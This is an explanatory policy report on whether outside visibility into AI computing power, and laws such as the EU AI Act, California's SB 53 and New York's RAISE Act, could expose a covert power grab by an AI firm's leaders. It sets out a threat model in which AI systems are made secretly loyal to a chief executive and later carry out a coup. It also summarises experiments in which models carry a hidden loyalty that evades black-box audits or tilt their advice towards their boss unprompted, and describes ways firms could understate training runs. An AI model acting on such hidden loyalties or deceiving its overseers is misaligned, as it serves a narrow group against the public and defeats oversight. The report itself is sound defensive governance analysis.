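# Compute visibility as a check on covert private AI power grabs

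## Covert private power grabs and what computing power can reveal

Compute visibility is what people outside an AI firm can know about how much computing power exists, who controls it, what it runs and for whom. Specialists use "compute" to mean both the calculations that train and run AI and the chips that perform them. They are interested in monitoring compute because it is harder to hide than a finished AI system. The strongest systems are produced in large buildings full of specialised chips, which a handful of companies make and which draw as much electricity as a town, whereas a finished system is a file that somebody could carry out on a few disks. Most proposals for monitoring compute are meant to enforce safety rules or treaties, but monitoring might also serve as a check on a covert seizure of power by the people who run an AI firm.

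Suppose a firm's leaders have an AI system far stronger than any other in the world. They have not released it, they use it for their own ends, and they tell nobody outside the firm. Could a government or the public find out from the firm's chips, buildings and power supply in time to intervene?

Part of that situation is already ordinary, since leading AI developers do hold unreleased models stronger than their public ones. In March 2026 a misconfigured publishing system at Anthropic exposed nearly 3,000 internal documents, which revealed an unreleased model that the firm considered its most powerful to date (The Decoder, *Anthropic leak reveals new model "Claude Mythos"*, 2026). In August the firm's own risk report disclosed another internal model, stronger than its best public one, if Gizchina's account in *Anthropic's Secret Model 2 Beats Mythos 5* (2026) is accurate. In November the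 Axios article *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) reported that some staff at Anthropic and its rival OpenAI thought certain internal models too dangerous to release. Nothing in these reports points to a power grab, and Anthropic confirmed that the March model existed when the press asked. But the news came from a leak, a company document and worried employees, not from chip counts or power readings.

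### How a private power grab could work

A power grab is an illegitimate seizure of political control, by force or by disabling the institutions that limit power. Historically, it has required many people's help. In the podcast interview *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups* (AXRP), Davidson, who works at the research group Forethought, draws on Naunihal Singh's book *Seizing Power* to explain why. A military coup succeeds once soldiers expect it to, because nobody wants to be on the losing side of a fight with fellow soldiers. So the plotters capture the radio station and announce that the generals are with them, which becomes believable when nobody contradicts it. A tenth of the army can be enough if the rest stand aside, but the plotters still need that tenth, and any of those soldiers can refuse or reveal the plot. Sufficiently capable AI could do their work instead.

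With Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, Davidson worked out the argument at length in Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), which names three risk factors:

- Singular loyalty: AI systems replace the staff of a firm, a ministry or an army, and openly take their orders from one person or a small group.
- Secret loyalty: somebody trains into an AI system a hidden disposition to serve a particular person or group, while the system appears to serve its users or the public.
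- Exclusive access: only a few people can use the most capable AI, either because their firm has left its rivals behind or because they have shut out their own colleagues.

Exclusive access to an AI is most dangerous when the AI amounts to a decisive capability, one great enough for its holder to overcome those who would resist a power grab. *Extreme power concentration*, a profile by the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, describes one form of this as an "overwhelming cognitive advantage", a lead in skilled AI labour so large that its holder could persuade others to cede power or rapidly build a secret military force. No test score or amount of compute defines such an advantage, so an outsider cannot look for it directly.

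Solving the technical problem of controlling AI does not remove the danger of a power grab. *Extreme power concentration: a map and research directions* points out that obedient AI, which reliably does whatever its owner wants, would give immense power to whoever controls it.

In one scenario Forethought describes, automated research leads to a coup. A firm builds AI that can do AI research as well as its own scientists can. Management replaces most of the scientists, which makes commercial sense, and the replacements follow the chief executive's instructions. The AI researchers are numerous and fast, so progress accelerates and the firm pulls ahead of its close competitors. It keeps its best systems to itself, citing safety or security. The chief executive then orders the AI workforce to make the next generation of systems secretly loyal to him, and that generation does the same to its successor.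 No human colleague remains who could object or report it. Outside testers, who have only weaker AI to help them, find nothing wrong. The state buys the systems, eventually for its armed forces, and they later carry out a coup on the chief executive's orders. If the army stays human, Forethought sees other ways for someone with exclusive access to the best AI to take power, such as using AI labour to design and manufacture weapons in secret.

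Most of this path lies in internal deployment. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, define this as making an AI system available for use exclusively within the organisation that developed it. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) warned that firms may have strong strategic and economic reasons to keep their most advanced systems internal for as long as they are in use.

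The leaders need not have planned a power grab in advance. Executives want obedient AI for everyday reasons, and Forethought expects that some would think of seizing power only when they saw a clear opportunity. There may therefore be no plot to detect during the months when computing use is heaviest.

### What has evidence behind it

Much of the path is conjecture. Forethought says that all three risk factors depend on AI far more advanced than that of April 2025, and that singular and secret loyalties also depend on key institutions adopting it. Nobody has shown that AI can outperform the best human experts across weapons design, political strategy and cyber offence, or that automated research would give one firm a lasting lead. 80,000 Hours lists reasons why such a lead might not last. The acceleration could die down, letting other firms catch up. Commercial competition could lead firms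 to keep offering customers strong models. And if progress came to depend less on giant training runs, more firms might reach the frontier.

The evidence is strongest for the early steps. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha et al., 2026) collects what the firms disclose about handing research over to AI. At Anthropic, the share of AI research and development that AI "leads" rose from under 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August. AI leads a task when it does most of the work from a high-level request while people supervise. These are the company's own figures, and people there still set the broad direction and make the big decisions.

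Researchers have demonstrated secret loyalty on a small scale. In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) trained open models of three sizes to encourage extreme acts in favour of one politician, but only when a user already held extreme views that would benefit him. The models did so in about 70% of the conversations meant to trigger this, and almost never in similar conversations about other politicians. The auditors could question the models but not look inside them. Their standard tests caught nothing unless they knew which politician to ask about. Even then, the best test on any of the main models succeeded in only 17% of attempts. Inspecting the training data worked better, but that requires the firm to hand the data over. The loyalty was narrow and the models were modest. A loyalty that operates across all sorts of situations and passes from one generation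 of AI to the next remains hypothetical.

Real AI products have shown weaker signs of loyalty to individuals. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* (Kwon et al., 2026) mentions a commercial frontier model that systematically consulted one person's views before answering some politically sensitive questions. Under the definition in Forethought's *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties*, that would count as a secret loyalty only if someone had caused it deliberately and not disclosed it. In *Loyalty Capture* (2026), an experiment with eight frontier models and 5,757 trials, models gave investment advice to a fictional company. They tilted it towards the personal interests of the chief executive they reported to, without being told to. This suggests that models can favour their boss unprompted, although slanting investment advice is very different from helping with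 a coup.

### Training, inference and the hardware formula

Training is the computation that produces or further improves a model: the chips adjust billions of internal numbers, called parameters, until the model performs well on its training material. Inference is the running of a trained model to do work, such as answering a question or writing a program. The unit for both is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation. A chip has a speed in FLOP per second, and a training run has a total in FLOP. The total follows from four quantities:

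training compute = number of chips × peak speed per chip × time × utilisation

Utilisation is the fraction of their peak speed that the chips deliver in practice. They lose the rest while waiting for data, exchanging results and recovering from faults.

Take 100,000 H100s, a type of Nvidia data-center chip that serves as a common yardstick, each with a peak speed of about 10^15 FLOP per second. Let them run for 100 days, which is 8.64 × 10^6 seconds, at 40% utilisation:

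10^5 × 10^15 × 8.64 × 10^6 × 0.4 ≈ 3.5 × 10^26 FLOP

An outsider cannot work out this total from the number of chips alone, because the same cluster could carry out three such runs in a year and start a fourth, or carry out none. Peak speed can also vary. An H100 runs about twice as fast if the developer accepts less precise numbers, which would double the total. But the chip count does set a ceiling. At 40% utilisation and the speed above, whatever its owner claims or conceals, the cluster cannot exceed about 1.3 × 10^27 FLOP in a year.

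The formula also works for inference, and it shows why the end of a training run is a dangerous moment. The cluster in the example delivers 4 × 10^19 useful FLOP per second. If we assume, for illustration, that one copy of a model able to do an expert's work needs 10^15 FLOP per second, the chips that trained the model could immediately run 40,000 copies around the clock. Forethought thinks that AI companies could afford to run millions or billions of copies by 2030, provided that AI by then needs no more computation than a human brain.

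Compute reveals less about how much those copies could achieve than about how capable the model is. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) observes that the compute spent on running AI is more loosely linked to its effect on the world than training compute is to its ability. For instance, an owner can have many copies of a smaller model propose answers and then pick the best, getting results that would otherwise take a larger model.

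### Capacity, control, workload and purpose

The phrase "seeing compute" covers four different kinds of knowledge, and physical evidence gets weaker from one to the next.

There is good evidence of capacity, meaning how much compute exists and where, because large numbers of chips need a big building, cooling and a heavy power supply. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* put the demand of a leading AI supercomputer, even in early 2024, at up to dozens of megawatts, as much as tens of thousands of American homes. The paper adds that few suppliers make the chips and that compute comes in countable units, which gives a second way to estimate the total.

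Control of compute depends on who owns or rents it. An aerial photograph of a data centre does not show who is using the machines inside, and a firm that wanted to hide could lease them through other companies. The evidence is mostly in sales records, leases and cloud accounts. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes a duty, modelled on banks' identity checks, for cloud providers to establish who their large customers are and who ultimately owns them.

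Workload means what the machines are doing, especially whether they are training a model or running one. Training leaves some physical signal because it makes thousands of chips work in step, so the building's power draw rises and falls with them. In simulations reported in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026), a power meter was enough to distinguish at least 96% of training runs from a declared inference workload, with a false-alarm rate of 1%, as long as the operator did not try to disguise them. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cautions that power readings alone cannot separate AI training from other heavy computing, such as climate simulation. The simulations do not resolve that problem because they tested training against inference.

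Physical evidence reveals almost nothing about an AI's purpose, meaning whom it works for and what it is used to do. Ten thousand copies of a model draw the same current whether they are used to search for new medicines or for weaknesses in a country's constitution. Internal deployment, as Kwon and Casper point out, produces none of the customers, reviews or independent tests that come with a product on sale, so outsiders depend on what the company chooses to disclose.

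The hardware formula gives a rough idea of how little compute the decisive act could need. Lamerton and Roger instilled their loyalty by training on 60,237 synthetic conversations, going through them about 1.35 times. Training takes roughly six FLOP per parameter for each token, or word fragment, of text. If the conversations averaged 1,000 tokens (again an assumption), their largest model, with 32 billion parameters, needed about 1.6 × 10^19 FLOP. One H100 at 40% utilisation does that in eleven hours, and it is about one twenty-millionth of the compute used by the run in the example above. Instilling a broad loyalty in a frontier model would surely need more, but it could take thousands of times more and still not stand out among the firm's normal workloads.

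### What must hold for visibility to work

For compute visibility to check a covert power grab, five conditions must hold together:

1. The dangerous capability requires a great deal of compute.
2. That compute leaves traces which outsiders can pick up.
3. The traces of a power grab differ from those of ordinary business.
4. Somebody sees them in time.
5. That somebody can act on them, and does.

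As an illustration, if each of the five conditions had an 80% chance of holding given that the earlier ones hold, all five would hold about one time in three.

A firm most clearly needs a lot of compute when it trains a frontier model from scratch. That need is less certain once AI does the research. Forethought expects automated research to greatly speed up progress in algorithms, and better algorithms could make a firm far more capable on chips it already has, without a new building that photographs could reveal. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) examines the worry that developers could also make a large run harder to trace, and so evade registration, by spreading it over scattered hardware, which recent methods have made more feasible.

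Compute visibility seems weakest at distinguishing a plot from ordinary business. Every leading AI firm buys chips in bulk, trains models constantly, keeps its newest model internal for a while and uses it to help develop the next one. A firm whose leaders meant to seize power would do the same. But visibility can still help expose a plot when combined with other evidence. A register of data centers gives inspectors a list of sites to visit and a total to compare with the firm's own account, and a large block of compute that no known product or project explains is a good reason to start asking questions.

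Whether the questions come early enough depends on the lead time, the time between a usable warning and the point when it is too late to intervene. A firm that reported every quarter could start the 100-day run in the example just after one report and finish nine-tenths of it by the next. If automated research compresses years of progress into months, much could happen before anyone has read the second report. Someone with legal authority must then act on the warning, possibly against the firm that supplies the government's own AI. The firm's staff may be no help by then, because an owner whose AI obeys him does not need people who might stall or refuse.

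## What AI firms must tell governments and the public

As of December 2026, two laws, the European Union's AI Act and California's SB 53, require AI firms to tell a government about their largest models. New York and Illinois have passed laws similar to California's that take effect on January 1, 2027. The US federal government has no equivalent, although it came close to having one in 2024. All four laws identify these models by a compute threshold, an amount of training compute above which a legal duty applies. Only the European law requires firms to disclose how much compute a model took. None of the laws requires firms to report how many chips they have, or how many copies of a model they are running and for whom.

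Rules that take effect only when a model is released would miss a covert power grab, so detecting one depends largely on which duties begin earlier, when the firm trains the model or starts using it internally.

### The EU AI Act and models that stay in-house

The AI Act places its heaviest duties on "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk". The European Commission's Q&A *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) describes these as the most advanced models of the day and any others with an equivalent impact. The Act sets an initial threshold of 10^25 FLOP of training compute to capture them. The cluster of 100,000 H100s in the earlier example would pass this threshold on its third day.

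A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of its model meeting the threshold, or of learning that it will. The European Commission's *Article 52*, in the July 2026 text of the Act, requires the notice to include the information needed to show that the model meets or will meet the threshold. The provider may argue that its model exceptionally poses no systemic risk. The Commission can also classify a model as a systemic risk on its own initiative, even if nobody reported it. It publishes a list of systemic-risk models, leaving out trade secrets.

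The notice can come before training ends. Recital 112, one of the explanatory paragraphs before the Act's articles, says that training takes considerable planning and that firms allocate the compute in advance, so they can know before a run ends that it will cross the threshold (copy published by the law firm Mishcon de Reya). On a plain reading, a firm that commits to a run of 3 × 10^26 FLOP must report it within two weeks, perhaps months before the model exists. Neither California's law nor the two that follow it in January would give a government that much warning of a particular run.

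It is unsettled whether the duty applies to a model that a firm uses only internally. In *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act*, a memorandum from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, Pistillo (2025) sets out the arguments on both sides and calls the question open.

A firm that never sells its model can claim, based on the Act's wording, that the Act does not yet regulate it. The Act applies to AI *systems* when a provider puts them into service, which it defines to include supplying a system "for own use in the Union". For general-purpose *models*, it mentions only placing them on the market. Its definition of a general-purpose model also excludes models that a firm uses for research, development or prototyping before placing them on the market.

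Pistillo replies that a model can do very little on its own. To automate research with it, a firm has to connect it to code, data, computing resources and permissions, and the result is an AI system. When staff start using that system, the firm has put it into service for its own use. Under Recital 97, if a firm builds its own model into its own system and puts the system into service, the model counts as placed on the market. On any other reading, the Act would oddly cover in-house systems built on weak, specialised models but not those built on the strongest. Commission guidelines also treat at least some use for "internal processes" as placing a model on the market.

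Recital 97 exempts models that a firm uses for purely internal processes, provided that the processes are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect anyone's rights. But the next sentence, in Mishcon de Reya's copy, says that models with systemic risk "should always be subject to the relevant obligations". This strongly supports covering a frontier model, although a recital can only guide how an article is read and cannot overrule it.

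A firm could also argue that it is exempt. The Act does not apply to models that a firm develops and uses solely for scientific research. Pistillo reads this narrowly, borrowing a distinction from EU chemicals law between research at laboratory scale and research towards a product. On this reading, the exemption would cover training a small model to study how deception arises, but not using a model to build the firm's next commercial one. The distinction is less clear if an AI invents a learning method of general interest and the firm then adopts it. The Act also exempts research, testing and development before a system goes into service, so a firm might claim that it owes no notice while the model is still in training.

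The Act's geographic scope is a bigger weakness. The Act covers a foreign firm that puts a system into service in the EU, has staff there who use it, or sends its output there. It is unclear how "in the Union" applies to in-house use. A Californian firm whose Dublin office works with the model is arguably covered, but a firm that keeps the model and its output inside the United States probably is not. A chief executive with something to hide could easily keep the European offices from working with the model.

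Developers can follow a voluntary Code of Practice to show that they comply with the Act. The Code lists the ability to automate AI research among the sources of systemic risk. In the passages that Pistillo quotes, signatories promise to report how they have used a model and expect to use it, including to develop and evaluate other models, and how they intend to develop it further over the next six months. An overseer would want this kind of detail, but signatories owe the report when they place a model on the market, which again raises the question of whether in-house use counts as doing so.

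### California's reports on internal use

*California Senate Bill 53* (SB 53, 2025) has no such gap because it explicitly mentions internal use. It followed SB 1047, a 2024 bill that the legislature passed but the governor vetoed.

SB 53 defines "frontier models" as broadly capable models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP. The total includes the original run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) or other material modification, so a firm cannot stay below the threshold by dividing the work into stages. A firm becomes a "frontier developer" when it starts training such a model, even if it never releases it. Most duties apply only to "large" frontier developers, those that together with their affiliates had revenue of more than $500 million in the previous calendar year.

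A large frontier developer must publish a safety framework that explains how it manages catastrophic risk from internal use of its models and how it reviews that risk before using a model extensively in-house. It must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule the firm specifies. Frontier developers of any size must report a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident threatens imminent death or serious injury, they must tell a suitable authority within 24 hours.

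The public sees much less. The internal-use summaries are exempt from the state's public-records law, and only officials with a specific need to know may read them. Under SB 53, a firm must publish a report on a particular model only when it deploys the model, meaning that it makes the model available to a third party for use. Giving outsiders access mainly to test the model does not count as deployment. For a model used only in-house, the public gets the framework, which may be entirely general, but no report on the model.

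Even the confidential summaries might contain nothing about a planned power grab. The State of California defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also have done one of these things:

- given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
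- carried out a cyberattack or a serious crime such as murder or theft "with no meaningful human oversight";
- evaded the control of its developer or user.

An obedient AI that helps a chief executive seize power acts under human direction and does not evade anyone's control. Unless the plan involved one of the listed weapons, the firm could omit it from every quarterly summary and still be reporting honestly. The definition of a critical safety incident comes somewhat closer to covering such a plan, since it includes a model that deceives its developer to subvert monitoring. A secretly loyal model might deceive the firm's safety staff in this way. But the deception must demonstrate a materially increased catastrophic risk, so the definition of catastrophic risk limits this provision too.

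SB 53's revenue test leaves another gap. A firm that never sold anything could raise billions from investors and train a frontier model while staying below the $500 million annual revenue threshold. Unless an affiliate's revenue put it over that threshold, it would have to give California only incident reports, not a framework or internal-use summaries. Even a large developer need not state in its summaries how many chips it assigns to internal work or who directs those chips, because SB 53 does not specify what a summary must contain.

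### New York and Illinois from January 2027

New York's governor signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act in December 2025 and an amendment to it in March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The amending bill, the New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, has the same threshold, revenue test and definition of catastrophic risk as California's law. It also requires the same internal-use summaries, except that a firm needs the regulator's agreement to use a schedule other than quarterly. Firms must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours. The reports go to a new office within the Department of Financial Services, which may pass them to other parts of government and add reporting requirements by regulation.

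New York goes further than California by requiring registration. A large frontier developer must have a current disclosure statement on file to develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state, even in part. The statement gives the firm's trading names, principal address, New York offices and contact persons. It must also list everyone who beneficially owns at least 5% of the firm, or at least 50% if the firm is publicly traded. Firms renew the statement every two years, or sooner if something material changes, and the office publishes a list of the firms that have filed.

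From this register, officials can see who owns a developer, which is evidence of who controls it. But the register lists only firms, not their models or buildings. Ownership is also an imperfect guide to control, since a chief executive with a small stake may decide everything the AI does while a 5% shareholder has no say. The New York act also covers only models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in the state, so a firm could exempt a secret model by keeping it elsewhere.

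Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) reports that Illinois became the third state with an AI safety law when its governor signed SB 315 on July 6, 2026, despite the Trump administration's strong opposition to state regulation of AI developers. Under the version of the bill in the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, firms send their internal-use summaries to the state's emergency management agency, and the freedom-of-information law does not cover those summaries. According to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, firms must also file a disclosure statement much like New York's, starting in January 2027, and renew it every year.

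Illinois also introduces outside audits. From 2028, a large frontier developer must publish its framework and hire an independent auditor every year. Within 30 days of receiving the auditor's report, it must publish a summary of the findings and a redacted copy of the report. The audit covers the section of the bill that requires firms to send internal-use summaries, so the auditor would check whether the firm had sent them. Neither California nor New York requires this outside check.

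### The federal scheme of 2023 and 2024

The United States once planned a reporting system based on compute. On October 30, 2023, President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, which *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* calls the first living example of a compute threshold. In September 2024, the Commerce Department proposed a rule on regular reporting based on the order.

The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024) would have required firms to report any training run of more than 10^26 operations. They would also have had to report acquiring or building a cluster with a theoretical peak of more than 10^20 operations per second and a network faster than 300 gigabits per second. The 100,000 H100s in the earlier example have about that peak speed. At 40% utilisation, they would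 pass the training-run threshold in 29 days. Neither requirement depended on whether a model was released, and a firm would have had to report a large enough cluster whether it was used for training, serving customers or standing idle.

The rule would have required firms to report by email every quarter, on fixed dates, listing everything they planned to do in the next six months that met a trigger. Commerce would then have sent questions, which firms had 30 days to answer, with a further seven days for any clarification. The questions would have covered current and planned training, who owned and possessed the model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), how the firm protected them, and the results of safety tests. Commerce could also have asked about any activities or risks that raised national-security concerns, which was broad enough to include what a firm did with an unreleased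 model. A firm that had reported once and had nothing new to declare would still have had to say so every quarter for seven quarters.

The six-month outlook would have given the government at least three months' notice of any run a firm planned half a year ahead. But a firm that already had the chips could have decided late and fit most or all of a run between two filing dates, without giving that notice. Developers usually plan such runs much further ahead, but a firm that wanted to avoid notice would not have to.

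The network condition also meant that a firm could have avoided the cluster trigger by linking several sites through slower connections. The trigger for training runs would still have applied, because it did not depend on where the chips were, but a group of sites that only ran finished models would have set off neither trigger.

The scheme never took effect. President Trump revoked the executive order behind it when he took office in January 2025, and Commerce never finalized the rule. The administration has instead relied on voluntary arrangements. King & Spalding's *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access* (2026) describes one of these, Executive Order 14409, issued in June 2026. It invites firms to submit certain models for cybersecurity testing up to 30 days before a planned release, so it does not cover models that a firm has no plans to release.

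### Bills in Congress and reports on energy

Senator Mark Warner of Virginia introduced two relevant bills in a package he presented on July 21, 2026. One, S.5061, would create a public register of frontier models. Providers would have to register a model before introducing it into interstate or foreign commerce, and give the National Security Agency access to it at least 21 days beforehand. The bill defines a frontier model by its performance on tasks that pose serious risks to security, the economy or public health, not by a compute threshold. A federal board would develop tests to measure that performance.

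That definition could include a dangerous model that took too little compute to train to meet a compute threshold. But it is poorly suited to finding secret models, because officials cannot test a model they do not know about, whereas a large training run may leave other evidence. As King & Spalding describe it, S.5061 ties both registration and access to a model's entry into commerce, so it seems to leave out a model that a firm keeps to itself.

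The other bill, S.5054, would apply to any data center with a power demand of at least 25 megawatts, whether or not it runs AI. Operators of new sites would file estimates of their electricity use, water use and backup power at least 180 days before opening. Operators of existing sites would report within 180 days of enactment and then every year. The Department of Energy and the Environmental Protection Agency would publish the annual figures, and the bill would cancel any confidentiality clause that prevented disclosure.

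Assuming each H100 uses 1.4 kilowatts, including its server and cooling, 25 megawatts would supply about 18,000 of them. At 40% utilisation, they would take about 160 days to reach 10^26 FLOP. A firm could therefore slowly train a model above the state thresholds at a site just below the bill's limit. Training a model nearer the frontier would need a larger site, which would have to be reported, but the report would show only the site's capacity.

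The EU's 2023 Energy Efficiency Directive already requires operators to report every year on the energy and water use of data centers with at least 500 kilowatts of installed computing equipment, enough for a few hundred H100s. This threshold is far lower than the American bill's, but the European database publishes totals and keeps the figures for individual sites confidential. The requirement also applies only within the EU, so it provides no information about a cluster in Texas.

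Both of Warner's bills were still proposals in late July, when King & Spalding thought they were unlikely to pass in their current form before the session ended. If they don't pass, they will lapse when this Congress ends in January 2027. In the House, Lori Trahan and Jay Obernolte have advanced bipartisan proposals on AI transparency and safety standards. Leading AI companies have suggested a body funded and run by the industry, modelled on the one that oversees American stockbrokers.

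### Objections to mandatory reporting

Critics of the 2024 proposal attacked its compute threshold first. The Center for Data Innovation, a technology-policy think tank, argued in its *Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security's Proposed Rule* that computing power is a poor measure of risk, because a large model may be harmless while a smaller one that performs better may be dangerous. It wanted reporting requirements to depend on performance instead.

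This is a serious objection. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* cites research suggesting that better algorithms improve language models as much every nine months as doubling the compute would. If that pace held for three years, a capability that once took 10^26 FLOP would take one-sixteenth as much, about 6 × 10^24, which is below even the European threshold. The article defends thresholds as a first filter that should lead to closer scrutiny and be updated regularly. A firm can estimate how much compute a model will use before training it, but cannot do the same for performance. This helps considerably in catching a secret project, though less so if the firm has secretly found much better algorithms. From 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend changes to the definitions every year and consider whether people outside the firm can verify them.

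The cost of reporting is a weaker objection, at least for the firms that matter here. At an assumed price of $2 per H100-hour and 40% utilisation, a run of 10^26 FLOP costs about $140 million, so a firm that can pay for one can also afford a quarterly report. The Center for Data Innovation worried more about open-source projects, whose many informal contributors may not know who "owns" or "possesses" a model. A rule could treat such projects differently without much loss, because a model that anybody can download gives nobody exclusive access. New York has already exempted accredited colleges and universities in the state when they do academic research on AI.

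Trade secrets are a more serious concern. A firm's training plans for the next six months would be valuable to rivals and foreign intelligence services, so a government office that held every firm's plans would be a tempting target. Akin's *BIS Proposes Reporting Requirements for Large AI Models and Computing Clusters* (2024) notes that the Commerce Department asked for advice on how to collect and store sensitive data.

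A register of sites could also help an attacker. Large data centers are hard to hide, so publishing their addresses might add little risk. But the filings under S.5054 would include the type and capacity of each site's backup power, the fuel stored there and the building's distance from the property line, all of which would interest a saboteur.

The usual reply is that governments can see more than the public does, as existing laws already provide. New York and Illinois will publish the names of the firms that file, but keep the firms' internal-use summaries confidential. California lets a firm remove trade secrets and security details from what it publishes, but the firm must keep the full version for five years and describe what it removed and why, as far as secrecy and security allow. A register of data centers could likewise publish each site's owner and approximate power demand, but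 show the site's layout and backup systems only to inspectors.

Compute reports are a weaker check on a power grab if they are confidential. If only a few officials read them, only those officials can notice that a report is missing or does not make sense, and a firm's leaders have fewer people to mislead, pressure or win over. Publishing a few basic facts, such as which firms have filed and how much compute each controls, would let journalists, rivals and the firms' own staff check those facts against what they know.

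### One firm under each rule

The table shows what each rule requires, or would require, of a hypothetical Californian firm with revenue above $500 million. The firm trains a model with 3 × 10^26 FLOP at its own 140-megawatt data center in the United States, then uses it only in-house. Staff in its California, New York and Illinois offices work with the model. Nobody in Europe uses it or anything it produces.

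| Rule | Status in December 2026 | Does it reach this model? | What the firm reports, and when | Who sees it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | In force | Probably not; arguably yes if staff in the EU used it | Notice showing that training passes 10^25 FLOP, within two weeks of knowing that it will | European Commission; public list of models |
| EU Code of Practice | In use, voluntary | Probably not, for the same reason | The model's uses, including in AI development, and plans for the next six months | European Commission |
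| EU energy reporting | In force | No, the site is outside the EU | Energy and water use, yearly | Regulators; public totals |
| California SB 53 | In force | Yes | Summaries of internal-use risk assessments, normally every three months; critical incidents within 15 days; a general safety framework | State emergency office; public sees only the framework |
| New York RAISE Act | From January 1, 2027 | Yes, because staff use it in New York | Ownership and contact details, every two years; summaries as in California; critical incidents within 72 hours; a general safety framework | State financial regulator; public sees the framework and a list of filers |
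| Illinois SB 315 | From January 1, 2027; framework and audits from 2028 | Yes | Ownership and contact details, yearly; summaries as in California; critical incidents within 72 hours; audit report, yearly | State emergency agency; public sees a list of filers, the framework and a redacted audit |
| Commerce Department proposal | Never took effect | Would have | Training runs and large clusters, quarterly, looking six months ahead; answers to questions within 30 days | Commerce Department |
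| S.5061, register of models | Bill | Apparently not, unless the firm introduces it into commerce | Registration before that happens; access for the National Security Agency 21 days ahead | Public register; agency tests the model |
| S.5054, data centers | Bill | The building, but not the model | Electricity, water and backup power, 180 days before opening and then yearly | Energy and environment agencies; public |

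## Checking whether reported training runs are true and complete

All of these rules depend on what firms report about themselves. A firm could report a training run but understate how much compute it used, or it could leave the run out altogether. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025) describes how a regulator might detect either. The European Commission's science service, the Joint Research Centre, published the study, which deals with the EU AI Act and gives its authors' views, not the Commission's. Its checks for understated runs would be of little use in the United States, because no American law requires a firm to state a compute figure.

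### Two estimates of one run

A regulator can ask a firm to calculate a run's compute in two ways and see whether the answers agree. One way is the hardware formula given earlier, which multiplies the number of chips by their peak speed, the time and the utilisation. The other starts from the model and its training material:

training compute ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

The factor of six is the approximate number of operations that training takes per active parameter for each token. The model first makes a prediction, which takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. The training software then works out how each parameter should change to improve the prediction, which takes about four more. Active parameters are those the model uses for a given token. Some models send each token through only a few of their parts, and the parameters in the other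 parts do not count.

Llama 3.1 405B, an open model from Meta, has 405 billion parameters, all of them active. Meta trained it on about 15.6 trillion tokens:

6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP

A more detailed calculation, which allows for the extra work of processing long texts, gives 4.06 × 10^25 operations, a difference of about 6%. At 40% utilisation, the 16,384 H100s Meta used would need about 67 days to perform that many operations. If Meta had reported a run of one week, the estimate based on chips and time would have been about a tenth of the estimate above, and a regulator would have known that something in the report was wrong.

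Honest estimates seldom match exactly. For 23 models with enough published detail, Erben and colleagues report that the estimates differ by a factor of 1.4 on average, and earlier research they cite found a largest gap of about a factor of two. Some of the difference comes from utilisation, which is usually 20% to 60% and which a firm may know only roughly. Peak speed also causes errors, because it depends on numerical precision and a single run can mix 8-bit and 16-bit formats. The hardware formula also includes everything the chips did during the run, while the other formula leaves out minor calculations.

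The combined effect of these errors is limited. Taking utilisation from the wrong end of the usual range changes the result threefold, and assuming the wrong number format doubles it. If a firm made both mistakes in the same direction, its result would be off by a factor of six. Erben and colleagues would treat a gap of more than tenfold as evidence that the firm had broken the rules.

A firm can understate a training run without making its reported figures inconsistent. For example, it can make a run of 3 × 10^26 FLOP appear to be below the European threshold of 10^25 by dividing both the reported number of tokens and the reported training time by forty. The compute estimates based on each figure will still agree. Erben and colleagues acknowledge that comparing a firm's own figures with one another cannot expose this kind of fraud. To detect it, the regulator needs access to the hardware,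 or at least a figure that someone outside the firm recorded.

### Electricity use and cloud records

Electricity use is one such figure, if it comes from the utility's meter rather than from the firm. The 100-day run on 100,000 H100s in the earlier example would use about 336 gigawatt-hours, again assuming 1.4 kilowatts for each chip with its server and cooling. If the firm claimed that the run lasted three days, the meter reading would be more than thirty times what a three-day run would use.

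But the meter covers the whole building, so the firm could plausibly say that the chips spent the other 97 days serving customers or running experiments. *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025*, a roundup from the research organisation Epoch AI, cites press reports indicating that most of OpenAI's compute in 2024 went to experiments rather than final training runs or inference. An electricity bill therefore limits how large a run could have been, but a high bill does not prove that a large run took place.

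Firms that rent chips from cloud providers leave more detailed records. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) examined what providers already know about their customers, drawing partly on interviews with six providers. To bill customers, a provider has to record how many chips each one had and for how long. Multiplying the number of chips by the rental time and the chips' peak speed gives the most compute the customer could have used, a figure the customer can hardly falsify.

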